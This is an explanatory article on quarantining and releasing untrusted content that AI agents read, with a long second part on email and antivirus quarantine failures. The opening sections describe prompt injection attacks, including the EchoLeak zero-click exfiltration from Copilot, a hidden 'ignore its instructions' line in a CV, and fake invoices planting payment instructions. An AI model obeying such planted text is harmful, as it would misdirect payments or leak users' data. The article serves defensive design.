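# Quarantine and release of untrusted content read by AI agents

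## Why text read by an agent can be as dangerous as a file that is run

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and can call tools to read mail, open files, search the web or send payments as it carries out a user's task. Much of what it reads comes from outsiders, and anyone can send an email or put up a web page containing words meant to change what the agent does next. The obvious answer is quarantine, which mail gateways and antivirus programs have used for decades to keep suspicious messages and files where they can do no harm until a rule, a test or a person releases them. Quarantine is harder to apply to what an agent reads, because it relies on the difference between having a file and running it. That difference mostly disappears when an agent reads text, since the text can change what the agent does as soon as it is read.

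Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent that is allowed to read mail and files, schedule payments and send email. A supplier emails an invoice with an attachment. Most invoices the agent receives are genuine, but criminals have started to write messages aimed at agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) recounts that on 22 October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security observed fake invoices for around $88,000 that contained instructions invisible to humans and meant for email agents. Earlier that month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Barracuda, had found similar double-purpose messages.

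### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the application, does everything else, in a cycle that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out formally. For the invoice it runs roughly like this:

1. The user types "pay the invoices that came in this week". The application adds the request to the context, which is all the text the model sees when it chooses its next step. The developer's standing instructions are already there.
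2. The application sends the context to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, in this case a request to read the inbox.
3. The application runs the tool and appends the result to the context. The supplier's email is now part of it, word for word.
4. The application sends the longer context back to the model, which returns the next call: open the attachment. The attachment's text goes into the context as well.
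5. The cycle repeats, through a scheduled payment and perhaps a confirmation email, until the model returns a final answer instead of a tool call.

Outside text enters the model's context whenever the application appends a tool result. From then on, the model chooses every call with the supplier's text in that context, including the call that moves money. The application doesn't have to run a call just because the model requests it, so the point between request and execution is a natural place for a check. A bare agent has no such check and runs every call the model requests.

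Each message in the context carries a role label (system, user, assistant or tool), so the application knows which words came from the user and which from the inbox. But before every query, it joins all the messages into a single string. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's inputs by how trustworthy they are. It classes the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and reference databases and training data as somewhere in between. All but the training data end up in the same context, divided only by textual separators.

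### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to change what the agent does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the system, because the recruiter feeds the CV in. A line planted in the accounts agent's invoice might contain new bank details, or a request for copies of last month's correspondence.

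The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example, and a careless program executes them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence so far, and nothing in that calculation separates commands from material to work on. Developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user, but a model still has to infer the difference from the text each time.

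An agent can misjudge the source of the text it reads. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that this depends more on how the text sounds than on its role label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

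Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, and accounts that only call the problem unsolvable are out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic called a later model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust yet on an external benchmark of injections that arrive through content.

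These are good results, but they don't rule out successful attacks. If the scenarios are treated as independent, zero successes in 129 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and real attackers can write emails unlike those in the test set. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks typed into a chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, which is how an invoice arrives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. Even if that conjecture is wrong, a company that lets an agent pay bills has to decide what happens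 when the model is fooled.

An agent forbidden to act on anything in outside content could not process an invoice, which is an outsider's request for payment. The agent is supposed to act on the amount, account and date it gives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that agents often need to take up new instructions mid-task, and that attackers exploit this flexibility. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective in existing tests because they suppress outside content, but fail on tasks where the agent has to use it. The accounts agent must therefore let the invoice influence the payment in some ways but not others.

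### Files and text

A malicious program attached to an email usually does no harm until somebody opens the file or the computer runs it. Before then, the mail server can store it, copy it, fingerprint it and forward it to an analyst. Occasionally, a flaw in a preview pane lets a document do damage before anyone opens it. Processors also have a "no-execute" bit, which marks a region of memory as data and stops the machine from running anything stored there.

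Like a file that hasn't been run, text in a mailbox is inert until a model reads it. But reading is the agent's job, and reading a planted instruction is equivalent to running it. An instruction hidden in an invoice can affect the model as soon as the invoice enters its context. The effect can also come late, because the text stays in the context. An instruction from the first email may alter a payment to somebody else ten calls later.

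A quarantine for text must therefore either keep the text away from any model that can act, or let the model read it and hold back the model's actions. Text is also harder to inspect than a file. An analyst can open a suspicious file in an isolated virtual machine and watch what it does, a technique called detonation. But a second model brought in to inspect a suspicious text has to read it, and the text may manipulate that model too.

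Malware scanners also find little in such text, because they look for code or for the fingerprints of known malicious files. "Please note our new bank details" contains no code, and honest suppliers send it often. Whether it does harm depends on who wrote it and what the reader can do. If a thief sends it, an assistant that only summarises mail will produce a misleading summary, but the accounts agent may pay the thief. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much either because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

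### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows all this in a product that thousands of businesses were using. Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and gives its own account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). The attacker only had to send an employee one email, from any address, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. The email could sit in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a work question. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions in it, and put sensitive details from the rest of its context into a web request that the attacker could read.

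Conventional mail security had nothing to catch, because the message had "no malware attachments, just text", as the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) puts it. The email also passed Microsoft's prompt injection filter, because it was worded for a human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia considers such a message inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The repair took about five months. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. The flaw was made public on 11 June, after the full fix. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer,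 told Goldman that the basic design flaw was using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak on a real system, and Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, but no customer is known to have lost data this way. The demonstration is strong evidence that plain text could get through several layers of protection at a large vendor, but it doesn't show how often criminals manage the same.

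Copilot also had fewer powers than many agents have now. It couldn't send email on its own, so the researchers had to find a roundabout way to get the data out. The accounts agent has tools for sending email and scheduling payments. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, says in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions.

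### Quarantine, release and the two kinds of error

For the accounts agent, quarantine means keeping the invoice where it cannot cause a payment or an email until a rule, a test or a person releases it. In the strict version, the invoice stays in a folder that the agent cannot open. In a looser version, the agent reads the invoice, but the application blocks every consequential action (a tool call that changes something or sends data out) while the invoice's text is in the agent's context. Costa and colleagues use the looser kind of policy in their example of a malicious email.

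Release is the decision to let the held invoice, or something derived from it, influence what the agent does. The company might release only part of the document, such as the amount, the due date and the invoice number, and keep the covering letter in quarantine permanently.

Either decision can go wrong. A false hold quarantines a genuine invoice, or blocks a legitimate payment because of it. The supplier is paid late and a clerk spends part of the morning finding out why. If this happens every day, somebody will switch the control off. A false release lets a harmful invoice out of quarantine or never holds it, and the company may lose money or leak the contents of its mailbox. The EchoLeak email was a clear case of false release, because a filter examined it and let it through.

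The false hold rate is a share of harmless items and the false release rate is a share of harmful ones, so the two are easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 invoices arrive in a month and two are harmful. A test that wrongly holds 1% of harmless invoices and catches both harmful ones will hold about twelve, of which ten are genuine. Most of the invoices the clerk reviews will therefore be false alarms, even though the test correctly releases 99% of harmless ones. If a looser setting cuts the false holds to one or two but misses one of the harmful invoices, the clerk will have far less to review, but the company may be much worse off. Neither rate on its own is much help in judging whether a control is worth having.

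Controlling the invoice takes six stages: label, test, track, hold apart, release and recall. When the invoice arrives, the application labels it as coming from outside and tests the text for planted instructions. It tracks what the agent derives from the invoice, so that an account number copied into a payment form is still marked as coming from the supplier. This inherited mark is usually called taint. The application also holds the text apart from the model that chooses the tool calls. A rule, an automatic check or a person then releases whatever the task needs. If the invoice turns out to be harmful, the company tries to recall it by cancelling the payment before the bank sends it and deleting anything the agent has saved to memory. It cannot recall an email that the recipient has already read.

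## How email and anti-malware systems hold, test and release files

Microsoft Defender for Office 365 is a security layer for business email that tests files with a feature called Safe Attachments. Microsoft publishes detailed rules for how the system tests, holds and releases suspicious files. Suppose the company with the accounts agent uses Defender, and the supplier's invoice arrives as a PDF.

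### From arrival to verdict

Exchange Online Protection (EOP), Microsoft's basic mail filter, first runs a quick scan of the PDF that mostly finds known malware. If it finds nothing, Safe Attachments opens the file in a virtual machine to observe its behavior. Microsoft says that scanning typically finishes within 15 minutes, but that retries and processing can prolong it.

The test checks for bad behaviour, such as a PDF that starts another program or contacts a strange server. A hidden instruction to an accounts agent does nothing in the virtual machine, so a clean result is weak evidence that the text is safe for an agent to read.

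Organisations that pay for Defender get Safe Attachments automatically, and an administrator can choose how it responds. "Off" skips the test for selected recipients, and "Monitor" delivers dangerous attachments and tracks where they go. The other two settings, "Block" and "Dynamic Delivery", both quarantine malicious files but differ in what the recipient gets while the test is running.

### Block and Dynamic Delivery

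Block, the default, holds the whole message until the test is over. If the PDF is clean, the message arrives a few minutes late. If it is malicious, Defender quarantines the message and blocks later copies of it. A fifteen-minute delay hardly matters for an invoice due at the end of the month, but it's annoying for somebody on the phone waiting for a contract.

Dynamic Delivery avoids most of the wait. Defender delivers the body of the email at once, with a placeholder for the attachment. The recipient can preview most PDFs and Office documents in a safe mode while the test runs, and can open or download the real file once it passes. If the file is malicious, Defender quarantines the message, which the recipient may already have read.

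The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, chooses Dynamic Delivery over Microsoft's default in its published design for secure cloud systems. According to ASD's *Safe attachments*, the reason is that people can preview most files while Defender still scans the attachments and quarantines malware. If scanning times out or fails, ASD's design redirects the email to a chosen address, where staff can recover a legitimate message or investigate a malicious one.

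Delivering the body early is riskier when the reader is an agent. The accounts agent could read the covering email, including any instructions planted in it, while Defender is still testing the PDF. Block would only postpone the problem, because detonating the attachment doesn't test the wording of the email.

### Who may release a held message

The accounts department may be able to recover a genuine invoice that Defender quarantined by mistake, depending on why Defender held it. Microsoft sets default permissions for each verdict, and administrators can change some of them with a custom policy. Microsoft's *Quarantine policies in cloud organizations* describes the limits on these changes, and its *Quarantined email messages in EOP and Defender for Office 365* gives the retention periods.

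| Why Defender held the message | What the recipient may do by default | The most an administrator can allow the recipient | How long Defender keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk mail, spam, ordinary phishing, or a sender who seems to be impersonating somebody | View, release or delete it | Release it | 15 or 30 days by default; adjustable from 1 to 30 in custom policies |
| High-confidence phishing | Nothing | Request its release | The same |
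| Malware found by the ordinary scan | Nothing | Request its release | 30 days, fixed |
| Malware or phishing found by Safe Attachments | Nothing | Request its release | 30 days, fixed |
| A mail rule written by the organisation itself | Nothing | Nothing | 30 days, fixed |

Administrators cannot remove the limits on the dangerous verdicts. If a custom policy lets recipients release malware, Defender still only gives them a button to request release. The request alerts the administrators, and one of them approves or denies it. This makes sense because the recipient is the person the attacker is trying to fool. Someone expecting an invoice is likely to believe that a file called "invoice" is harmless.

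The default for malware can also harm honest senders, because the recipient can't see the quarantined message and isn't notified about it. If Defender wrongly classifies the supplier's invoice as malware, the accounts department may not find out until the supplier asks why nobody has paid. An administrator can set a custom policy that notifies recipients every four hours, daily or weekly, and lets them request the message.

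When the retention period ends, Defender permanently deletes the message, so a message that nobody reviews ends up the same as one an administrator rejected. Files in SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, Microsoft's services for storing and sharing documents, are removed from quarantine after 30 days, but those in SharePoint or OneDrive stay where they were, still blocked.

### Attachments with a password

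Some suppliers put a password on their invoices to keep bank details private. Criminals do the same to stop scanners from inspecting their files. When Microsoft detonates a password-protected file from SharePoint, OneDrive or Teams, it tries a list of known passwords and patterns. If none works, the contents remain untested.

In July 2026, Microsoft announced a Defender setting for password-protected attachments and scheduled the worldwide rollout for August. According to Microsoft's *MDO Encrypted email attachment protection* (2026), Defender quarantines the message when it can't scan or detonate such an attachment. The recipient can then enter the password, and Defender detonates the file just before releasing it. The setting covers Office documents, PDFs and common archive formats such as ZIP and RAR, and an administrator can exempt some of these categories.

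Defender normally holds a message because the test found something, but here it holds the message because the test could not run. This is safer, but it also means holding every harmless locked file whose password Defender can't obtain. That may be why Microsoft leaves the setting off by default and suggests that organisations try it on a small group first.

Administrators can release the message without the password. This seems to be the weakest part of the design, because Defender still can't open the file and the administrator has to judge it from the sender and the circumstances. Recipients do have to enter the password, and a smaller problem is that this gets people used to typing passwords into a security page. Microsoft tells users to enter only the attachment's password, never those for their work or bank accounts, and to release only messages they were expecting from a sender they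 have validated.

Check Point's *Password Protected Attachments Protection* limits the number of wrong password guesses. It delivers the released file only to the email's original recipients, so anyone else who obtains the release link and guesses the password doesn't receive the file. Check Point also has an option that lets users restore a quarantined email through a link.

### Gaps in coverage

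Safe Attachments protects only the recipients its policies cover, so a file can lose that protection when someone forwards it. If a clerk whose mailbox uses Dynamic Delivery forwards an invoice to someone not covered by a Safe Attachments policy, Microsoft delivers the attachment without a scan or a placeholder. If the new recipient has a policy with Dynamic Delivery, they see the placeholder as usual.

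Dynamic Delivery also has many exceptions. It can't replace attachments in messages that use S/MIME, a standard for encrypting email, or in messages that are in public folders or that somebody has moved to an archive. It also doesn't work if the recipient's mailbox is on the organisation's own servers rather than in Microsoft's cloud, or if an inbox rule moves the message out of the inbox. The inbox rule exception is the most likely to affect an accounts department, because many companies have a rule that puts invoices in their own folder.

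Microsoft deliberately skips malware filtering for mailboxes that an organisation has registered for its security team, because the team's analysts need to receive suspicious messages intact. Connecting an agent to one of those mailboxes would be a bad idea, though a company might well want an agent to sort the reports that arrive there.

### Quarantine on a computer

Antivirus software on the recipient's computer may still stop a harmful file that gets past the mail system. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. The software first checks the file against lists and signatures of known malware, then may use machine learning to judge the file without running it. If these checks are inconclusive, the program runs when the user opens it, and a behavioural detector monitors what it does. Testing the file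 first in a sandbox (an isolated environment such as the virtual machine used for detonation) would keep the user waiting too long. A harmful program may therefore do some damage before the software detects it.

When antivirus software quarantines a file, it typically stops the program if it is running and moves the file to a protected folder. It usually encrypts or scrambles the contents so that nobody can start the program by accident, and records where the file came from. Restoring the file puts it back, unchanged, in its original place. The advantage of quarantine over deletion is that the user can recover a file held by mistake.

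The next scan can quarantine a restored file again. The usual remedy is an exclusion, a setting that makes the scanner ignore a particular file, folder or program. Exclusions are easy to make too broad. If a company excludes a whole folder to keep one harmless accounting tool working, the scanner will also ignore any malware that later lands in that folder. The exclusion stays in force until somebody removes it.

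### How long detonation has to watch

Detonation only works if the file misbehaves during the test. To find out how long that takes, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues ran 100,000 Windows programs for up to 15 minutes each (*Does Every Second Count?*, 2021). They ran the malicious programs, about 86,000 of them, on the day each first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. For all the programs, they recorded every block of code that was executed and when it first ran.

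Of the code that ran during the 15 minutes, 98% had run within the first two. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell malicious programs from harmless ones, using only programs that ran for at least five minutes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.968 with data from the first minute and 0.965 with data from the first five. The researchers recommend running programs for two minutes for most purposes, adjusted for how much the sandbox slows them down.

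The 98% is a share of the code that ran, and a single run typically exposed only 10% to 40% of the code in the program. The rest may be unimportant, or it may be the harmful part, which runs only under certain conditions. Blackmoon, a family of banking malware, tries to insert itself into particular programs, and it quit because none of them was running on the test machine. The researchers also excluded about a tenth of the malicious samples because they had done too little, and some of these had probably detected the sandbox. Because the result covers only malware that ran properly, it makes sandboxes look more effective than they are.

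The simplest way for malware to outlast a short test is to wait. In the same experiment, 3.1% of the malicious samples paused for more than three minutes in total, and 2.3% for more than ten. A sandbox can defeat this by skipping the pause and moving its clock forward. To see how many sandboxes did this, the researchers submitted a harmless program that reported back whenever a sandbox ran it. Of the 32 sandboxes that responded, only four shortened the pauses, and running times ranged from 30 seconds to four minutes. Küchler and colleagues estimate that between 2% and 3% of samples would completely evade a sandbox without this countermeasure. The data are from 2019 and 2020, and the share of sandboxes that skip pauses may well be higher now because doing so is easy.

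### Malware that behaves differently when watched

Some malware looks for signs that it is running in a test environment and does nothing harmful if it finds them. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) tested 183,340 programs with a new tool that recognises 53 ways of avoiding analysis. More than 40% of the malware from 2020 used at least one of them, compared with about 30% in 2016. *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) found a slower rise, of 12% over ten years.

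These figures count attempts, many of which fail. A sandbox that held every program that inspects its surroundings would also hold harmless ones. A program may check the size of the screen to arrange its windows, for example. Maffia and colleagues found four supposed evasion techniques that legitimate software commonly uses, so a rule against them would cause false holds. They also found that malware had become less likely to check for virtual machines. They attribute this to many companies now running their real servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoided them would miss too many victims.

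A program's behaviour can also vary without any attempt to hide. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues point out in *When Malware Changed Its Mind* that a program may act differently from one run to the next because of the computer it is on or the time it runs. One uneventful detonation is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Kaya and colleagues measured how well antivirus software that learns from sandbox recordings detects malware on real computers. Three published detection methods catch about 95% of malware in sandbox tests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless programs. On recordings from real computers, with the same false alarm rate, such detectors caught about 17%. Training on recordings from real computers raised this to 49%, and further improvements to the training raised it to 52%.

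The drop from 95% to 17% doesn't mean that email sandboxes miss five out of six malicious attachments. The recordings came from about 26,000 programs on customers' computers, and the malicious ones had all got past an antivirus vendor's defences at the time, so they were unusually hard to detect. The researchers estimate that harder samples alone would reduce the 95% to about 60%, and they attribute much of the remaining drop to differences between how programs behave in a sandbox and on a real machine. An email sandbox judges a file by running it in the sandbox, so it doesn't have to apply what it learned there to a real machine. The study does show that a high score on a standard collection of malware is a poor guide to performance on the files that matter most, which are those that earlier checks have missed.

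Sandbox developers keep adding countermeasures, and language models now help write them. In *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of what the malware did before it stopped early. The models wrote rules to get the sandbox past the check that had stopped the malware, and the system revised any rules that failed. This worked for 79% of 334 real samples, and the researchers could identify the malware's family in 47% more cases than existing analysis platforms could. The study used malware that seemed to be hiding, so the 47% is not an estimate of how much ordinary sandboxes miss in everyday email.

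They also tested four major sandboxes with a public collection of 228 evasion checks, and 17 of the checks worked against at least one sandbox. Well-known tricks therefore mostly fail, but an attacker can run the same collection and use the ones that work. None of these studies measured how often Safe Attachments lets malware through.

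## When email and malware quarantine gets it wrong

Microsoft puts Defender for Office 365's overall miss rate for malicious email at 0.003% and its rate of wrongly blocked clean email at 0.001%, according to Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025). If the second figure is a share of all clean email, a company that receives 1,000 genuine invoices a month would have one wrongly blocked about every eight years.

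These are Microsoft's measurements of its own product, and a missed message counts as a miss only if somebody later discovers it was malicious. The miss rate is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's comparison with add-on filters from other companies, which put the average gain from adding one at 0.24% for malicious messages. If both figures were shares of malicious mail, the add-ons would be catching eighty times as much as Defender misses, which is impossible. The figures must have different denominators or describe different mail.

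An average also obscures how false holds cluster. A filter may work well for months until one bad rule starts holding genuine mail for many customers at once.

### A week of false holds in Exchange Online

On 5 February 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, began quarantining genuine messages as phishing. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), the alert that closed the incident, puts the start at 12:26 a.m. UTC and the end at 2 p.m. on 12 February, seven and a half days later.

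The cause was a rule for judging URLs (web addresses) that Microsoft had updated to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. *Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026) summarises the company's preliminary report. Microsoft traced the fault to a logic error in a system for detecting new kinds of credential phishing, in which criminals try to steal passwords. The system wrongly flagged thousands of legitimate URLs. A mistake about one URL can affect many emails, because a company may put the same link in the signature of every email it sends.

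A fault stopped people using Exchange Online and Teams from opening some links and caused Exchange to quarantine some emails. IBTimes UK's *What Is Phishing?* (2026) reports that the fault trapped both incoming and outgoing mail.

Administrators also received alerts, which Microsoft later confirmed were false, that somebody had clicked a potentially malicious URL. An administrator unsure whether a quarantined message was dangerous might have taken an alert about the same link as a second piece of evidence, even though the quarantine and the alert probably came from the same mistake.

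Undoing the damage took a week, partly because other bugs in Microsoft's signature systems delayed the rollback of the rule. Withdrawing a rule also doesn't release the mail it has already caught. Okemwa (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* that, during the incident, Microsoft was reviewing the release of held messages and checking that legitimate URLs were unblocked. Releasing everything from that week would have been quicker but would have let out real phishing too. On 11 February, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* still described the recovery as a partial success at best. Microsoft released the last of the messages the next day.

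Customers could not always rely on allow lists of trusted senders, because some "high confidence" phishing verdicts override those lists, according to IBTimes UK. By default, recipients can't see messages quarantined under such verdicts, so many people may not have known that anything was missing. A company that kept quarantined messages for less than a week could also have permanently lost genuine ones before Microsoft released them.

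Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the incident affected. IBTimes UK mentions delayed contracts and missed deadlines but names no organisations. Microsoft said, rather vaguely, that it was reviewing how it implements URL rules to reduce similar errors. An obvious precaution would be to try each new rule on a small share of mail first and watch for a jump in messages held, but Microsoft did not commit to this in its closing alert.

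### Other incidents at Microsoft

Similar errors had occurred in Exchange Online before. For about four hours on 26 August 2024, it quarantined some emails containing images as malware, according to Spam Resource's *Microsoft 365 was quarantining some image-containing emails (EX873252)* (2024). Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts* lists three more incidents in 2025. In March, the anti-spam system quarantined valid messages. In May, it marked email from Gmail accounts as spam. In September, an error stopped people from opening URLs in Exchange Online and Teams, much as happened the following February.

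A mistaken signature match caused the 2024 incident, and IBTimes UK attributes the Gmail incident to a machine learning model. Replacing one kind of detector with another would therefore probably not end the problem. Because a hosted filter serves many organisations, a small mistake in any of its detectors can hold a lot of mail.

Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Email Security Blocks Legitimate Business Mail Unexpectedly* reports that Outlook and Hotmail have been rejecting, rather than quarantining, legitimate business email since 5 November 2026. Most of it comes from domains without DMARC, a standard that helps receivers detect forged sender addresses. Rejection can do less harm than quarantine because the sender gets an error message and can phone the customer or send the invoice another way. A supplier whose invoice is quarantined may hear nothing until the payment is overdue.

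### McAfee and the missing Windows file

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent customers a set of virus definitions, DAT 5958, that caused its software to wrongly flag a core Windows file as a virus. The file, svchost.exe, runs many Windows background services, including networking. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, collected reports from administrators that day. The affected computers, mostly running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, lost their network connections and kept restarting. Some administrators reported networks with thousands of computers down, and some organisations had to close until they could repair their computers.

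At first, users reported the same symptoms whether the file was quarantined or deleted, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*.

Many companies used McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator to send new definitions to all their computers. The program seems to have spread the faulty update faster, but it couldn't reverse the update because the affected computers were no longer on the network. In most cases, somebody had to go to each computer, start it in Windows' limited "safe mode", copy over a correction file, replace svchost.exe if it was missing, and restart. One administrator repaired some computers remotely with a start-up script, but only where McAfee's software hadn't moved or deleted svchost.exe. Another expected to visit 1,000 computers with a USB stick.

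Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* tells users to install the correction before they restore the file from quarantine, so that the scanner doesn't catch it again.

McAfee said that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business customers, and it promised to pay reasonable repair expenses. A low failure rate across all customers is little help to a company whose computers are all down.

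McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing environment. 404 Tech Support (2010) gives a fuller, second-hand account, based on what McAfee's chief executive and a visiting engineer told customers. An engineer had changed the test environment to match a government defence customer's, and nobody changed it back. This hid the problem with Windows XP Service Pack 3, so McAfee released the definitions without knowing about it.

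One administrator who commented on Bruneau's article said their organisation guarded against this kind of mistake by sending new definitions to a small group of computers first. This delays protection against new malware for the other computers. The accounts department's company could do the same with its antivirus software, but it has no comparable way to test a rule that Microsoft applies inside Exchange Online.

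Another commenter had added an exclusion for svchost.exe, which might have kept the computers running but would also have hidden a real infection in that file.

McAfee had made a similar mistake with an earlier update, DAT 4715. In reports to the SANS Internet Storm Center, published in *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up*, readers described files quarantined on more than 100 computers at one site. The scanner also flagged Perl, Dell's management software and Oracle database programs. One organisation became suspicious when the scanner found "infected" programs on an original Microsoft Office CD. The organisation warned that the scanner would do more damage than a real virus if it was set to quarantine or delete files automatically.

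### Work that depends on a held message

In the 2010 incident, McAfee's software quarantined svchost.exe without accounting for what depended on it. Email has dependencies too, but these are easier to overlook because a missing message doesn't make a computer restart.

Suppose an accounts agent runs every Friday with the instruction to pay the invoices that came in that week. Exchange Online wrongly quarantines a supplier's invoice on Thursday 5 February. The agent doesn't find it on Friday and reports, correctly, that it has paid every invoice in the inbox. Microsoft releases the message on 12 February, and the agent runs again on the 13th. If it searches by the date on the message, it will skip the invoice as belonging to the previous week, and the supplier will still be unpaid.

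A clerk might notice a missing invoice because the supplier usually sends one at the start of the month. An agent could run a similar check, but it is more reliable to keep a list of messages released late from quarantine and rerun the relevant task for each one. This requires linking the mail system's record of released messages to the agent application's record of the tasks it ran.

### Exceptions that let phishing through

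Wrongly quarantining legitimate mail can lead to malicious mail being wrongly released. After a week of complaints about missing mail, an administrator has a good reason to add an exception for a particular sender. Microsoft describes administrators allow-listing a sender "so users stop complaining", and warns that this often lets mail that looks like an attack go straight to executives.

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) gives some figures for July to September 2026 on how much harmful mail benefits from exceptions. THE Journal's *Phishing Threats Totaled 7.3 Billion in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft found about 129 million malicious messages in that period with false sender addresses at the domains of well-known business services. DocuSign, an online document-signing service, accounted for 29% of this activity in September.

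Some malicious messages reached recipients even though they had failed sender identity checks and Microsoft's filters had identified them as threats. In September, exceptions set by organisations or individual users applied to 63% of such messages with a recorded outcome. Most of the exceptions covered a whole organisation.

Better detection would not have stopped the messages in the 63%, because the filters had already recognised the threat and a customer's setting took precedence. The figure is not a share of all phishing or of the 129 million messages, and it doesn't show whether anybody opened the messages or lost an account.

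An accounts department could end up with such a setting after a contract sent through DocuSign gets stuck in quarantine on the last day of the quarter. To prevent another delay, an administrator might allow everything from DocuSign's domain. But anybody can write that domain in the sender field of an email, so a safer exception would apply only to messages that also pass the checks on the sender's identity.

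In February, high-confidence verdicts could override a customer's allow list, which made the false holds harder to fix. In September, customers' exceptions overrode the filters and exposed those customers to phishing. Whether filters or exceptions take precedence, their mistakes will take effect. Narrow exceptions with an expiry date would limit the harm, though somebody has to renew the ones the company still needs.

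### People who release messages

Recipients can also make this mistake with individual messages, because Microsoft's default settings let them release ordinary phishing. According to Microsoft's documentation, a quarantine notification shows the sender, the subject and the quarantine date. The attacker writes the subject and can often fake the sender, so two of the three details may be deceptive. Recipients can open a page with more information before they decide, but the notification may also include a release button. Good figures on how often people release real phishing this way are hard to find.

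Microsoft favours review by an administrator, which also leaves a record of who asked for the message, who approved it and why. If the message later turns out to be harmful, investigators can start with that record.

This works when requests are rare. In May 2026, an administrator posting on Microsoft's forum as evgeni (2026), in *Exchange Online*, reported that the service had begun quarantining hundreds of legitimate emails a day, and called releasing them by hand unsustainable and error-prone. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but the difficulty is plausible. Somebody who has just approved 200 genuine messages is likely to give the next one less attention, and so is more likely to release an attacker's message from the same queue.

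### Harmful mail found after delivery

Filters also release harmful messages because nothing looks wrong when they arrive. For example, some malware stays inactive until a short sandbox test ends. Defender therefore has a feature called zero-hour auto purge, which can remove a message from the inbox if Microsoft later decides it is malicious.

In its comparison with other companies' filters, Microsoft credits this feature with removing an average of 70.8% of the malicious messages that reached inboxes, and the other products with removing 29.2%. The two figures add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out harmful messages that nobody recognised. A customer can't use them to work out how much harmful mail stayed in the inbox.

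Sometimes the quarantine itself stops working. *User quarantine failing for Adaptive Email Security* (2025), from the email security company Tessian, records a fault that affected customers protected through Microsoft 365's programming interface. Between 23 December 2024 and 13 January 2025, the system failed to quarantine some messages. Tessian finished dealing with them on 27 January, so a message from the first day could have remained available for five weeks.

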